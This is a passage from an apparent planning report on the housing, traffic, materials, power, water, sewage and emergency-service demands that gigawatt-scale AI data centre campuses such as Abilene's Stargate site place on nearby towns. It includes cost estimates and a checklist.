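In reply, Abilene's mayor, Weldon Hurt, told Chow that the project had created thousands of jobs and brought business to hotels, restaurants and tradespeople. He also said the city had recently approved a 1,000-unit housing project. The head of the chamber of commerce said the market was responding to the demand. Reed suggested that the city had little time to plan after President Trump announced Stargate in January 2025, but crews had already been on the site for almost eight months by then. Hurt did not respond when Hunt and McAfee asked for an interview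 in the summer.

Barnett & Hill could not identify the 1,000-unit project and think it may overlap with about 800 apartments that the council has approved since May 2026. But Hurt mentioned the project in February, before those approvals. The closest match in their list of earlier decisions is a caravan park with 945 to 1,000 pitches, which the council approved as temporary housing on 8 January. If Hurt meant the caravan park, the project will add no permanent homes.

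Builders are adding homes, but many will be ready only after the Stargate workforce has passed its peak. The city issued permits for 1,020 houses and apartments in 2025 and for 1,424 in the first eight months of 2026. Gene Lantrip, a local builder, told The Texas Tribune that a house now takes him two months longer to build than before the data centres came. Even so, Barnett & Hill's average rent fell from $1.89 per square foot in April 2026 to $1.65 in October, though the October figure was still 16 per cent higher than a year earlier.

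### Local hiring, rentals, hotels and caravans

Hiring local people needs no new beds, but each electrician who leaves a housebuilder for the data centre slows down the supply of homes.

For a contractor, the open rental market is the cheapest way to house workers from outside the area. A worker who shares a house at the Abilene rents above pays about $27 a day, and no new housing has to be built. Other tenants bear much of the cost through higher rents. A contractor with a choice will therefore often leave workers to find their own lodgings, even when a camp would be better for the town as a whole.

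Hotels are just as quick to use, but workers who stay for months take rooms from visitors. When the developer of a camp near Cheyenne withdrew its plans, some residents pointed out that hotels and short-term rentals would now fill up just as the tourist season began (Jean, 2026, *Developer Puts Massive 5,600-Worker Cheyenne Man Camp On Hold*).

Caravan parks are cheap to build because workers bring their own homes. The park that Abilene's council approved in January for Vantage's workers has 945 pitches on 109 acres and costs $15 million, or about $16,000 a pitch, according to La Nación's *Finaliza en agosto*. The plan was to build it between March and August 2026. Another park on the same road has room for about 2,300 caravans. The council now allows no more than 10 pitches an acre, with two parking spaces per pitch, and in July it rejected a 149-pitch park near a lake. Chow told Texas Standard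 that the city's existing parks were full before the newly approved ones had opened.

The location of the parks matters to neighbours. Near Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana, Goldman visited a mile-long dead-end road that had eight houses until recently. Two parks under construction there will have up to 700 pitches.

### What a workforce camp costs

Dickens County, on the plains east of Lubbock, Texas, is close to the small-town case. Galaxy Digital is converting a Bitcoin mine there into a 1.6 GW data centre, and the lodging company Target Hospitality houses the workers. Target signed a $43 million contract for 250 beds in August 2025 and later added 800 beds for $89 million, according to Butler Eagle's *AI ‘man camps’ offer golf, free steaks to lure workers in Texas*. Together, the 1,050 beds cost $132 million, or about $126,000 each. The first 250 cost $172,000 each and the next 800 about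 $111,000, probably because the camp needed a kitchen, a dining hall and a gym from the start.

Target Hospitality (2026) expects to receive at least $49 million over two years for the last 400 beds, which is $122,500 a bed, or $168 a day. Building them takes a net investment of $15 to $18 million, or $37,500 to $45,000 a bed. The rest of the price has to cover meals, cleaning, security, other services and Target's profit. Workers normally pay nothing because the construction company covers the bill.

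At the same price, a two-year camp for the 1 GW campus would cost:

- in the city: 2,700 × $122,500 = $330 million
- in the town: 6,300 × $122,500 = $770 million

These sums are about 1 and 3 per cent of the cost of a $30 billion campus. An idle campus costs about $18 million a day, so a camp pays for itself if it prevents 18 days of delay in the city or 43 in the town.

A longer contract lowers the daily price. In April 2026 Target Hospitality (2026) announced a camp for about 4,000 people in North Texas, with at least $550 million in revenue over about five years. That comes to $75 a bed per day, plus a variable charge of $14 to $27 that depends on how many people stay. Target already owns many of the buildings, so a company without them would probably charge more.

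Camps are also faster to build than houses, but large ones can still take a year or more. The lodging company Civeo says it can open a basic camp in 90 to 120 days. Target allowed about four months for its last 400 beds in Dickens County but expects to need 12 to 15 months to finish the 4,000-bed camp. In January a developer asked another supplier, Atco, for 2,000 beds by April. An Atco executive told Bloomberg that this was impossible, according to the Butler Eagle. On a two-year project, the developer has to order a camp for several thousand people by the time the first crews arrive.

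Ordering housing early also has a cost, because some of it may sit empty at first. One camp near Hyperion opened at the start of 2026 with room for 500 people. By mid-February, 90 people were living in its mobile homes and 30 of its caravan pitches were in use. The camp's contractor had a multiyear agreement, so it could afford to wait for the workforce to grow.

### Permits and services at Cheyenne

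In spring 2026 a company called Iron Guard applied to Laramie County to build a camp behind Meta's site, just outside Cheyenne. Madison describes a plan for 5,600 beds in 800 modular buildings, each with seven rooms of about 116 square feet, plus 150 caravan pitches. Iron Guard planned to fence the camp, control entry and ban alcohol.

The notice to neighbours gave the maximum as 800 units and did not mention the seven rooms in each building. Charles Bloom, the city's planning director, complained that people might expect a much smaller camp. The same ambiguity can weaken a local limit unless the limit is set in beds. Kemmerer, a Wyoming town of about 2,400 people where developers want to house workers for a nuclear plant, allows a temporary camp of no more than 50 dwelling units, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Kemmerer Lays Groundwork For Possible Man Camp As Residents Object* (2026).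 If each unit had seven rooms, as in Iron Guard's count, the limit would be 350 beds.

Bloom also found that the application had no plan for sprinklers, hydrants or a second entrance and left water supply, sewerage and traffic unresolved. The application proposed a 10,000-gallon septic holding tank. If each resident produced 50 gallons of waste water a day, the 210 people in the first phase would fill the tank in about a day, and 5,600 people would fill it in less than an hour. The full camp would need a sewer connection or its own treatment plant. Arnold said the county would deal with these matters before it allowed any building to go up.

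The city and the county had different financial interests. Public funding depends partly on population, and the camp's residents would live outside the city limits. Bloom estimated that this would cost Cheyenne $46 million over ten years, or about $800 per camp resident per year. His estimate assumes that the census would count the workers at the camp, but they may have left by the next census in 2030. Bloom wanted the city to annex the site. Arnold said annexation would delay the camp by up to 18 months, and he preferred one supervised site to having 10,000 or 12,000 workers spread through the county's rentals and hotels.

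Residents of the south side objected that the area had only one grocery store and one urgent care clinic. One said sewage had already flooded her basement twice. Others feared crime, and the Butler Eagle notes that studies have linked some camps from the shale oil boom to higher crime. Companies such as Target say their new camps are different.

The county's planning commission recommended approval in May, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Two More Data Centers Possible* (2026). Iron Guard withdrew in June, before the county commissioners decided, and said it was looking at other sites. The withdrawal did not reduce the demand for beds. Jean reports that the county had 289 homes for sale in early June, compared with 450 to 550 in a balanced market. By October Laramie County had begun to require temporary housing for construction workers, according to Tolman's *Industrial development boom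 drives Laramie County’s new workforce housing requirement* (2026). Arnold had earlier said he wanted future data centre developers to put such housing on their own sites.

### The journey to work

If three-quarters of the 6,700 workers are on the day shift and each car carries an average of 1.25 people, the shift arrives in about 4,000 cars. One lane of a rural road can carry roughly 1,500 cars an hour under good conditions, so the cars would take more than two and a half hours to get through. Lorries, traffic lights and left turns would slow them further. The site entrance can be a tighter limit than the road. If a guard needs six seconds per car, each gate lane admits 600 cars an hour.

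Staggering the shifts is the cheapest remedy. With three start times an hour apart, about 1,340 cars arrive for each, just within the lane's capacity. Night workers leave at about the same time but mostly use the opposite lane.

Buses save more road space, and they work best when many passengers start from the same place. In the city example, 41 coaches with 50 seats each could carry the day-shift workers from a 2,700-bed camp, but the rest of the shift would still need 2,400 cars. In the town example, 95 coach trips would carry almost everyone and leave about 240 cars. Target's camps run shuttles to work. At Cheyenne, workers would have reached the camp through Meta's land instead of along residential streets.

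Planners should also check whether people can get out in an emergency. A resident near the Meta and Microsoft sites at Cheyenne told county planners that, during a prairie fire, lorries leaving the sites had stopped her neighbours from crossing the highway, so they drove into Colorado to escape.

Chow reports that workers clog the highway to the Abilene site every morning, and Goldman describes a stream of lorries at Hyperion before sunrise. Neither gives traffic counts or crash totals, so their accounts do not show how much more dangerous the roads have become. If all 6,700 workers commuted 20 miles each way in 5,400 cars, 300 days a year, the cars would cover about 64 million miles annually. At the American average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, there would be roughly 0.8 deaths a year. Rural roads are more dangerous than average, and driving tired after a 12-hour shift adds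 to the risk.

One or two deaths over a two-year project would therefore not prove that its traffic was unusually dangerous. A county can learn more by using the state's crash records, including injuries, to compare the roads to the site before and after construction began. The comparison needs several years of records from before construction and has to allow for the extra traffic, which requires a traffic count before work starts.

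### After the workers leave

Operators can remove a modular camp and reuse the buildings. Kevin Brendle, the top elected official in Dickens County, accepts that some of the economic gains may leave with the camp. But camps can stay for years. Galaxy's contractors can extend the last part of the Dickens camp to 2032, and the North Texas contract could run until January 2035. The head of the company that runs the half-empty camp near Hyperion thinks it may stay for 10 to 15 years, because Meta keeps enlarging the site. A county that wants the land back should put a removal date in the permit and ask for a bond to cover the cost of removal.

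Permanent housing carries a different risk, which is that demand may fall when the workers leave. Callarman compares Abilene with other Texas towns such as Midland in the 1980s, when the oil industry brought in workers and left a few years later. Barnett & Hill report that investors are buying houses in Abilene to let to temporary workers. Those investors could lose money if rents fall, while tenants would benefit.

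How far rents fall when the construction crews leave will depend on how many homes Abilene lacked before Stargate. The city has issued permits for about 2,400 homes since January 2025. If it was short of 5,600, as PadSplit estimated, local people could fill all the new homes and the city would still need more. If that estimate was too high, some could stand empty. Oracle expects 1,000 long-term jobs at the site, far too few to replace several thousand construction workers as tenants. For the next few years, workers at Vantage's campus may make up much of the difference, which would postpone any slump.

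## Supplying materials, roads, power, water and emergency services

A campus also needs stone, concrete, electricity and water from the surrounding area, and it adds to the work of the fire and ambulance services. Quarries and roads are under the most strain in the first months of construction. The power supply has to be ready when the first computers arrive, so the developer may need to order equipment before construction starts.

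### Counting the truckloads

A widely repeated estimate is that a 500 MW data centre needs 30,000 truckloads of materials, or 60,000 per gigawatt. It seems to come from FreightWaves' *The heartland's revenge*, by Craig Fuller, who founded and runs the freight news and data company. Fuller credits analysts at SONAR, the company's data platform, and gives no method. His figure covers concrete, structural steel and copper, while FreightWaves' *The 'Capacity Tax'* also includes fibre optics and generators in the same 30,000 loads.

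The *Flatbed report* from DAT, a rival freight data company, gives a higher number, 100,000 truckloads per gigawatt before the servers arrive, and calls it a back-of-envelope estimate. S&P Global's *Data centers pulling on already shrinking pool of US truck capacity* (2026) gives the same number without that caveat.

SONAR's national forecast is hard to reconcile with its figure for a single site. FreightWaves' *SONAR Sitrep* forecasts 18.9 million truckloads between 2026 and 2031. At 60,000 per gigawatt, that would be enough for 315 GW. The research firm Wood Mackenzie, which S&P Global cites, expects growth of 86 GW between 2026 and 2030. Power plants and lines outside the data centres could explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

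A traffic study offers a separate test. In 2023 the developer Rowan wanted to build a data centre of 1.125 million square feet off Tower Road in Morrow County, Oregon. Its consultants, Hughart and Hippenstiel (2023), in *Tower Road Traffic Volume Forecast*, listed the expected deliveries:

- 600 loads of soil or gravel
- 50 loads to bring in and remove heavy machinery
- 1,500 loads of concrete, at 10 cubic yards each
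- 60 loads of steel and 60 of other building materials

That makes 2,270 truckloads. A Morrow County agenda (2023) names Rowan Percheron as the applicant, and Quinbrook's *Leading hyperscale data centre developer at the heart of the AI boom* lists the Percheron campus's capacity as 300 MW. The rate is therefore about 7,600 truckloads per gigawatt, an eighth of Fuller's figure.

However, the Oregon list is much too short, because the consultants seem to have counted little more than the building's shell. Its concrete would be only 4.3 inches deep if spread over the whole floor area, with nothing left for foundations or equipment pads. The list has no separate entry for generators, cooling plant or servers. The consultants also assumed an average of 85 workers for 26 weeks, after a month of grading with 25 workers. That is about 47 person-years, whereas a 300 MW site would need 2,400 at the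 rate of 8 person-years per MW estimated from Abilene.

Adding up the truckloads of each main material gives a better estimate for a 1 GW campus. The Abilene campus has roughly 4 million square feet of buildings for 1.2 GW, according to The Texas Tribune, or 3.3 million per gigawatt. If the concrete in slabs, foundations, walls and outdoor pads would cover that area to an average depth of 18 inches, a 1 GW campus needs 183,000 cubic yards, or about 18,000 truckloads.

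The best evidence on truckloads of earth and gravel comes from the Stargate site in Saline Township, Michigan. The township's engineer estimated up to 300 trucks a day in early 2026, plus 80 more during foundation work (The Sun Times News, 2026). Hauling had begun in December (Ann Arbor Observer), and the engineer expected heavy traffic through March. At 300 loads a day for 85 working days, the total is about 25,000 loads, or 18,000 per gigawatt for the 1.4 GW site. This is probably a little high, because the traffic took time to build up.

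Steel, pipes, cable, electrical and cooling equipment, computers and waste might add another 10,000 lorry loads. The computers account for only 520 of these, assuming 5,200 racks at ten per lorry.

The total is 46,000 truckloads, so 50,000 is a reasonable estimate for 1 GW, with a range of 30,000 to 100,000. Fuller's 60,000 is plausible, although he has not shown how his analysts reached it.

### Concrete, quarries and heavy loads

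Spread over 500 working days, 50,000 truckloads average 100 a day. The peak would be higher than this because the earth, gravel and foundation work comes first. At Saline's estimate of 380 trucks a day, one would arrive every 95 seconds over a ten-hour day, and as many would leave.

Ordinary concrete begins to set within a couple of hours, so a contractor far from a supplier often builds a temporary plant on the site to mix cement, sand, stone and water. Crews can then pour at night and avoid traffic delays, and local suppliers remain free to serve other builders. The plant does little to reduce traffic, because the ingredients still have to come by road. Hughart and Hippenstiel assumed that on-site mixing would need about as many deliveries as ready-mixed concrete.

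The planner should also check whether quarries can supply enough stone. At 1.5 tons of sand and stone per cubic yard, the concrete needs about 275,000 tons. The earth and gravel loads, at 20 tons each, could add 360,000 tons if it all came from quarries. A quarry that produces 500,000 tons a year could not supply both in one year, even if it had no other customers. The county may then pay more or wait longer for stone to repair its own roads.

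Large transformers and the biggest generator sets can weigh 400,000 pounds or more, according to CarrierAtlas' *AI data center boom shifts freight patterns to heartland states*. That is five times the usual 80,000-pound limit for a loaded lorry on American interstate highways. The haulier needs a special trailer with many axles, a permit from each state on the route and an engineer's check of every bridge. If possible, a train carries the transformer to the nearest siding, and only the last few miles are by road. A 1 GW campus might need six transformers of this size, including a spare. Backup generators are lighter, but an edition of DAT's *Flatbed report* describes developers ordering hundreds per campus, each of which takes several lorries to move.

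Lorries are also scarce. S&P Global reports that large American carriers have cut their truck fleets by 15.5 per cent since 2022. According to DAT, hiring a flatbed lorry costs $2.95 a mile, 44 per cent more than a year earlier. This will rarely stop a data centre. If 50,000 loads travel an average of 50 miles at $3 a mile, haulage costs $7.5 million, less than an idle campus costs in half a day. Farmers and local builders who need the same lorries cannot absorb higher prices as easily.

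### Road wear and who repairs it

Traffic studies often leave out the construction period. In Yorkville, Illinois, the developer of an 18-building campus predicted limited traffic because the finished site would have few employees, but it gave the city no study of traffic during the 20 years of construction, according to Shaw Local's *2 roundabouts possible near planned data center in Yorkville* (2025). A standard study looks at peak hours once a site is open, but the biggest surge may come during construction and at other times of day, according to *Why data centers don't fit standard traffic assumptions* by the consultancy Kittelson & Associates.

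In State of Michigan's *Whitmer submits public comment in support of Stargate project* (2025), the governor's office said a state transport department study had given the project an "A" and found minimal effects on local traffic. Three months later, hundreds of gravel trucks a day were passing through downtown Saline, and residents were complaining of noise, dust and danger, according to WXYZ's *Saline residents demand relief from gravel truck traffic* (2026). Both accounts can be right if the study assessed traffic for the finished site.

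Permanent road works are easier to forecast. For a 5.3-million-square-foot campus in Pennsylvania, Kimley-Horn's *Transportation Impact Study for Project Atlas Data Center Campus Development* (2025) recommends a new two-lane township road, changes to one set of traffic signals and four turning lanes, each with 150 to 225 feet of queuing space.

Engineers measure road wear in equivalent single-axle loads, each equal to one pass of an 18,000-pound axle. Cars add very little wear by this measure. Tower Road in Oregon, which serves several large dairy farms, already carries about 940 lorries a day and about 150,000 of these loads a year. Hughart and Hippenstiel calculated that construction would add about 2,000 loads, less than 0.1 per cent of the road's 20-year total.

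At the same rate of wear per trip, 50,000 truckloads would add about 45,000 axle loads, only 1.5 per cent of Tower Road's 20-year total. But on a quiet county road with a design life of 100,000 axle loads, they would use up almost half of that life in two years. The inbound lane could wear more, since every lorry on it is full. The county engineer should compare the expected traffic with the design strength of each road on the route.

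A road-use agreement makes the developer pay for road damage. The City of Linn Valley has drafted rules that require a construction traffic plan covering routes, hours and road protection, and make the operator responsible for repairs. To avoid disputes, the county and the developer can film the road and test its strength before work starts and again when it ends. A bond is money the county can claim if the developer fails to pay, for example because the project collapses halfway. The agreement should also require repairs during construction, because construction traffic can turn a pothole into a broken road within weeks.

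Developers can also pay for policing. At Saline, Related Digital pays for Michigan State Police patrols on the main highway, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *Saline Twp. data center construction causing noise complaints, Oracle responds*. A resident interviewed for the same report was more worried about long-term damage to Michigan Avenue, which had already needed rebuilding several times.

### Connecting a gigawatt to the grid

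Electricity reaches a campus through a high-voltage line. Transformers in the main substation reduce the voltage, cables carry the power to the buildings, and smaller transformers reduce the voltage again for the equipment. Switchgear, which consists of switches and circuit breakers, isolates any part that fails. The substation needs spare capacity so that one failed transformer does not stop the whole site.

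The developer asks the utility for a connection of a given size. The utility then models the grid to see which lines, substations and power plants it would have to add. Once both sides have signed a contract, the utility can order equipment and build. A site beside a strong existing line may need only a short spur and a substation. A long new transmission line takes far longer. Bye's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* gives the usual time as about ten years, partly because every landowner and local authority on the route must agree.

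The utility needs to know the campus's peak demand and annual energy use. The standard campus has a peak demand of 1,000 MW. It would use 5.3 to 7.0 million megawatt-hours a year if its average draw were 60 to 80 per cent of peak, the range Epoch AI gives as typical. Some operators plan for a higher average. Amazon told Indiana regulators that its 2,250 MW campus could average 90 per cent, according to a document filed with the Kentucky Public Service Commission. At that rate, the standard campus would use 7.9 million megawatt-hours a year.

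Equipment can take longer to arrive than the buildings take to put up. DAT reports that some transformers, switchgear and batteries have waiting lists of several years. Firm delivery dates depend on the manufacturer and on which slots large buyers have already reserved. The table gives rough allowances for planning until a supplier provides a delivery date in writing.

| Equipment | Time to allow from order to delivery |
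|---|---|
| Large power transformer | 2–4 years |
| High-voltage switchgear | 1–3 years |
| Large gas turbine | 3–7 years |
| Small turbines, gas engines or fuel cells | 1–2 years |

On a two-year project, developers must usually order the large transformers before construction starts. A planner can test a promised opening date by asking whether the developer has confirmed delivery slots. The electrical systems also account for much of the budget. For a planned 1 GW campus in Lincolnshire, England, Construction Enquirer's *UK's biggest data centre plan breaks cover in Lincolnshire* puts them at 45 per cent of the £7.6 billion total and the building shells at 14 per cent, so a campus can have finished shells and still be far from running.

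### Generating power on site

Developers who can't wait for the grid build their own power plants. The Texas Tribune reports that nearly 60 American data centres plan to build gas plants. Small units are quicker to install than a conventional power station. At Abilene, building the turbines took 13 months. Cleanview's *High Performance Compute Data Center* describes an off-grid campus in Utah that broke ground in November 2025, received its first equipment in March 2026 and aimed to have 455 MW by the end of the year.

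Power plant prices vary with the technology. The Texas Observer opinion article *In Abilene, Stargate Project Puts AI Boom Ahead of Human Health* gives the Abilene plant's cost as $500 million, or $1.4 million per MW. Bye cites an Epoch AI estimate of $3.5 billion for a gas plant large enough to run a 1 GW data centre. A $2.65 billion order for 900 MW of fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it, works out at $2.9 million per MW. Cleanview thinks this order is probably for a Crusoe campus in Laramie County, Wyoming, where the first buildings should have power in the second quarter of 2027.

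A campus with no grid connection also needs a way to handle sudden changes in demand. The Utah project will combine gas engines with 1.1 GWh of batteries, according to ENR's *Joule, Caterpillar Partner to Deliver Utah 4-GW Power and Hyperscale Computing Campus*. If the campus drew 4 GW, those batteries would last about 16 minutes, so they can smooth short swings and cover the loss of an engine but can't replace the plant for long.

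Abilene's gas plant has ten turbines with a combined capacity of 360 MW, and the site also has 62 diesel generators, which add 186 MW if each produces an assumed 3 MW. The turbines and generators together could supply less than half of a 1.2 GW campus, so most of the computers would have to stop during a long grid failure. An early plan for the 1 GW Saline campus included a building with nine generators. Backing up that whole campus with diesel alone would take more than 330 generators of 3 MW each.

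In an investigation published by The Texas Tribune, the newsroom Floodlight reported that the developers of the Abilene plant used permits by rule and standard permits in 2024. Texas intends these for small, routine sources of pollution such as dry cleaners, and they require no public notice, comment period or environmental study. The plant's permits allow its turbines and generators to emit 1.6 million tons of greenhouse gases and 1,000 tons of other harmful pollutants a year.

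Crusoe says the turbines are only for backup, but the permits allow continuous use. Running at full power all year, the plant would produce 3.15 million megawatt-hours. The permitted greenhouse gas emissions equal about half a ton per megawatt-hour of that output, roughly what a simple gas turbine emits, so the plant could run almost all the time without exceeding the limit. Running for 200 hours a year would produce only about 2 per cent of the permitted emissions. A local authority that accepts a plant as backup could limit its running hours in the agreement with the developer.

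Omaira Garcia lives about 500 yards from the turbines. She told Floodlight that nobody warned her about the project, that dust from the site engulfs her house and that traffic has sometimes trapped her in her drive. She tried to sell the house but received no offers. Her 81-year-old neighbour, Paul Daniel, believes the house he meant to leave to his children has lost much of its value. Neither account measures the effect on health. The Texas Observer article cites a study that found 11 per cent more asthma among people living near power plants, but it gives no air measurements for Abilene. Crusoe told Floodlight that it takes concerns about quality of life seriously.

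The developers now want to add 41 turbines and 18 diesel generators. This time they need a major permit, which requires the best available pollution controls, detailed environmental review and public comment. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application* lists the application as still pending. Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the federal Environmental Protection Agency, told Floodlight that everything should have been in one permit from the start and that splitting it could violate federal policy.

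Permit thresholds shape other plans too. One data centre in Whitney, Texas, estimated its yearly emissions at 249.1 tons, just below the 250 tons that would trigger stricter rules. Enforcement may also be weak. A former employee of the Texas regulator said the agency had resolved 39 of more than 1,400 outstanding cases in a year. The agency replied that it had carried out more than 100,000 investigations and that few penalties meant most companies complied. The politics have also changed for developers who hope to repeat Abilene's approach. Axios' *The data center era that's reshaping America* (2026) reports that the governor froze new data centres in August 2026.

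### Sharing the cost of the grid

A data centre usually pays for the equipment that serves it alone, such as its substation and the spur to the nearest power line. People argue over who should pay for lines and power plants that also serve others, because the utility recovers their cost from all its customers over decades. If the data centre closes early or never reaches its planned size, the other customers still have to pay the remaining cost.

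Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on upgrades for a data centre campus and recovers $100 million a year from it. If the campus stopped paying, the utility's 500,000 other customers would each owe an extra $200 a year.

In July 2025, Ohio's regulator approved a tariff for the utility AEP Ohio that is meant to prevent this. A new data centre larger than 25 MW must pay for at least 85 per cent of the capacity it reserves, for up to 12 years including a four-year build-up period. A campus that reserved 1,000 MW but needed only 600 would have to pay for 850 after the build-up. This protects other customers from an exaggerated forecast, but they may still have to pay costs that last longer than 12 years.

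Supporters of existing rates argue that special rules are unnecessary. A county agenda packet published by the conservation group WWALS (2026) quotes Arizona's regulator as saying that data centres there already pay their fair share of new generation and infrastructure. It also quotes the Californian utility PG&E as saying that data centre growth benefits all its customers. The reasoning is that much of a grid's cost is fixed, so a large new customer can reduce everyone else's share. This works when the grid has spare capacity, but is less convincing when the utility has to build expensive new plants for the campus. Experience with smaller data centres also can't show what happens with one that draws a gigawatt.

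The project at Saline is paying for the battery system, and its developer, Related Digital, says in *Saline Township* that the utility's existing customers will see no effect. Whether that is true depends on the contract, especially the minimum payment and what happens if Oracle leaves, so a county or consumer group should ask to see those clauses.

### Water for cooling

Annual water use measures how much the campus takes from a river or aquifer, but the pipes and treatment works must be large enough for the hottest day, when a campus with evaporative cooling can use several times its daily average.

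Evaporating water removes a lot of heat, about one kilowatt-hour for every 1.5 litres. The tower also has to drain some water before the salts left behind become too concentrated. If it drains a quarter of its supply, it uses about 2 litres for each kilowatt-hour of heat. For 770 MW of computers running flat out:

- heat in a day: 770,000 kW × 24 hours = 18.5 million kWh
- water in a day: 18.5 million × 2 = 37 million litres, or about 10 million US gallons

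Over a year at 70 per cent load, the same method gives about 2.5 billion gallons. In a climate where outdoor air can do half of the cooling, the total falls to about 1.25 billion, or an average of 3.4 million gallons a day. That is a third of the peak, so a town that sized its waterworks from the annual total would run short in the first heatwave. For comparison, 10,000 residents who each use 100 gallons a day need 1 million gallons a day in total.

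Closed-loop cooling with air-cooled chillers avoids nearly all of this. The operator fills the pipes once and the same water circulates for years, with small additions to replace what is lost to leaks and maintenance. Saline will use this kind of system. Related Digital projected that the site would draw 20,000 gallons a day from its own well for drinking, sinks and toilets, according to The Sun Times News' *Saline Township reviews data center rezoning at special meeting*. With 450 employees over three shifts, that is 44 gallons each, which is high for a workplace and leaves some margin. The site would use 7.3 million gallons a year, less than 1 per cent of the evaporative campus's use. This is the developer's forecast, so the township should fit a meter and ask for monthly readings.

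Cooling that saves water uses more electricity. A 1 GW campus cooled like Abilene would have 700 MW for computers instead of 770 MW. Generating the extra power may also use water elsewhere, if the power station has cooling towers. A closed loop is usually the better choice in a dry county with a strong grid, while evaporation can make sense where water is plentiful and power is scarce, particularly if the campus can use treated waste water.

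### Sewage from the site and the workforce

Evaporative cooling towers produce wastewater that must be drained. On the hottest day this would be about 2.4 million gallons, too salty for many small sewage works. The operator may need its own treatment plant and a permit to discharge into a river. A closed-loop site produces only ordinary sewage. The Saline site will treat its sewage itself, so the township needs no new public works.

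The construction workforce can produce more sewage than the finished campus. At 15 gallons per shift, 6,700 workers on site create about 100,000 gallons a day. Those from outside the area also need showers, kitchens and laundries. At 50 gallons each:

- in the city of 130,000: 5,700 newcomers × 50 = 285,000 gallons a day
- in the town of 10,000: 6,600 × 50 = 330,000 gallons a day

A city can probably absorb its share of the newcomers, although a new caravan park may overload a local sewer. But the town suddenly has two-thirds more people to serve. Removing the newcomers' sewage in 5,000-gallon tankers would take 66 trips a day, so a camp's sewer connection or treatment plant must be working before the first residents arrive. The developer should pay for it, because the town may not need the capacity afterwards.

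### Fire, ambulances and hospitals

Lithium-ion batteries are an unusual fire risk in data centres. They can overheat in a chain reaction, with each failing cell heating the next. They release toxic and flammable gas, and a fire that appears to be out can start again hours later. In September 2025 a battery fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon burned for most of a day and shut down hundreds of public services. When a battery container catches fire outdoors, fire crews often let it burn out while they cool the containers around it. That is harder inside a building, so the distance between batteries and computers matters.

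Diesel is the other risk. A 3 MW generator burns roughly 200 gallons an hour, so 24 hours of fuel for Abilene's 62 generators would be about 300,000 gallons. To fight a diesel fire, crews need foam, a large water supply and barriers that keep burning fuel out of drains. Most sites also have their own fire detection and suppression systems, for which the Lincolnshire budget includes £185 million. The local fire service still has to know where the high-voltage equipment is, how to cut the power and who will open the gate at night.

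Small fire departments may struggle to serve a large data centre. When Saline Township's board rejected the rezoning in September 2025, its treasurer, Jennifer Zink, said the fire department and emergency services were not adequately prepared, according to Planet Detroit (2025). Related Digital sued two days later, and the two sides settled. Michigan Public's *Saline Township data center* (2026) reports that the companies behind the project now promise $14 million for the local fire department and community investment. In Abilene, Crusoe says its investments are helping to pay for new fire trucks.

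A single payment can cover equipment, but crews are an annual cost. Staffing one extra engine with four firefighters around the clock takes 12 to 16 people, or $1.2 to $1.6 million a year at an assumed $100,000 each. The county should also allow at least two years for delivery of a new engine, so it may need to rent or borrow one during construction.

Most emergency calls will be for workers' injuries, heat illness, heart attacks and car crashes, not for incidents involving batteries. If newcomers call ambulances at a rate of 100 per 1,000 people a year, 6,600 of them will make 660 calls, or almost two a day. Americans average roughly 0.45 visits to hospital emergency departments a year, so the same group would make about eight visits a day. A hospital serving only the town of 10,000 would see visits rise by two-thirds. In the city, 5,700 newcomers would add about 4 per cent.

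Workers are younger than the average resident, which should lower these figures, but dangerous work and the lack of a local doctor may raise them. Crowded roads also lead to more emergency calls. Around Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana, police recorded 9 crashes in 2024 and 64 from January to mid-September 2025, according to GoRyde, a company that sells commuter transport. The monthly rate rose about tenfold. A clinic on the site can treat minor injuries and save ambulance trips. It also gets people back to work sooner, which gives developers a good reason to pay for one.

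### Checklist for a campus of one gigawatt

The lead times below are planning allowances, except where the text above gives a source. For several items, who pays depends on an agreement that the county has to negotiate before it approves the project.

| System | Quantity | Lead time | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk materials | 50,000 truckloads (30,000–100,000); 300–400 a day at the peak | 6–12 months to secure quarries and concrete plants | developer |
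| Heavy haulage | about six transformers of 400,000 lb, plus generators | 6 months for routes and permits | developer |
| Roads | turning lanes, strengthening and repairs on the haul route | 1–2 years | developer under a road-use agreement; otherwise county or state |
| Grid connection | 1,000 MW; 5.3–7.9 million MWh a year | 2–5 years near a strong line; about 10 for a long new line | developer for its own connection; shared works depend on the tariff |
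| On-site generation | up to 1,000 MW, for $1.4–3.5 billion | 1–2 years for small units, 3–7 for large turbines, plus installation | developer |
| Water, evaporative | 1.25–2.5 billion gallons a year; 10 million on the peak day | 2–5 years for new mains and treatment | developer, through connection charges |
| Water, closed loop | about 7 million gallons a year; 20,000 a day | under 1 year for a well | developer |
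| Workforce sewage | 285,000–330,000 gallons a day from lodgings; 100,000 from the site | 6–18 months | developer or camp operator |
| Fire service | one more engine and 12–16 firefighters | at least 2 years for the engine | county, unless the developer agrees to yearly payments |
| Medical services | up to two ambulance calls and seven or eight emergency visits a day | 3–12 months to hire staff | patients' insurers, employers and the county |

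## Staffing the finished site and maintaining its power and cooling

A finished 1 GW campus needs a few hundred people, compared with several thousand during construction. Many of the permanent staff work in shifts, because a failed pump or circuit breaker can stop a building at any hour. Published job figures for a single site can differ more than tenfold, mostly because they count different things. A planner can check such a figure by listing the posts the site needs to fill and estimating the total from them.

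### The jobs on an operating campus

Facility engineers monitor the power and cooling from a control room, while electrical and cooling technicians inspect and repair the equipment. Server technicians replace failed parts in the racks. Network staff maintain the switches and the fibre-optic cables between them. Stores staff receive deliveries and track spare parts, and guards control the gates. A campus with its own power plant also needs operators and mechanics for the turbines or engines.

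Owners usually hire outside firms for security, cleaning and grounds. They also bring in manufacturers' engineers for specialist work on generators, chillers and battery systems, often because the warranty requires it. A separate company may run the power plant. The operator is more likely to employ the control room staff and server technicians itself.

Oracle's early recruitment at Abilene fits this pattern. Data Center Dynamics found advertisements for a senior operations manager, three site leads, a security manager and at least 35 data centre technicians, plus several night technicians. The list included no guards, possibly because a contractor supplied them. Applicants had to be willing to live within 50 miles of the site.

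### From posts to people

A post is one position that somebody fills for a whole shift. A post that runs around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 8,760 hours a year:

- without absences: 168 ÷ 40 hours a week = 4.2 people
- with leave, sickness and training: 8,760 ÷ 1,760 hours a year = 5 people

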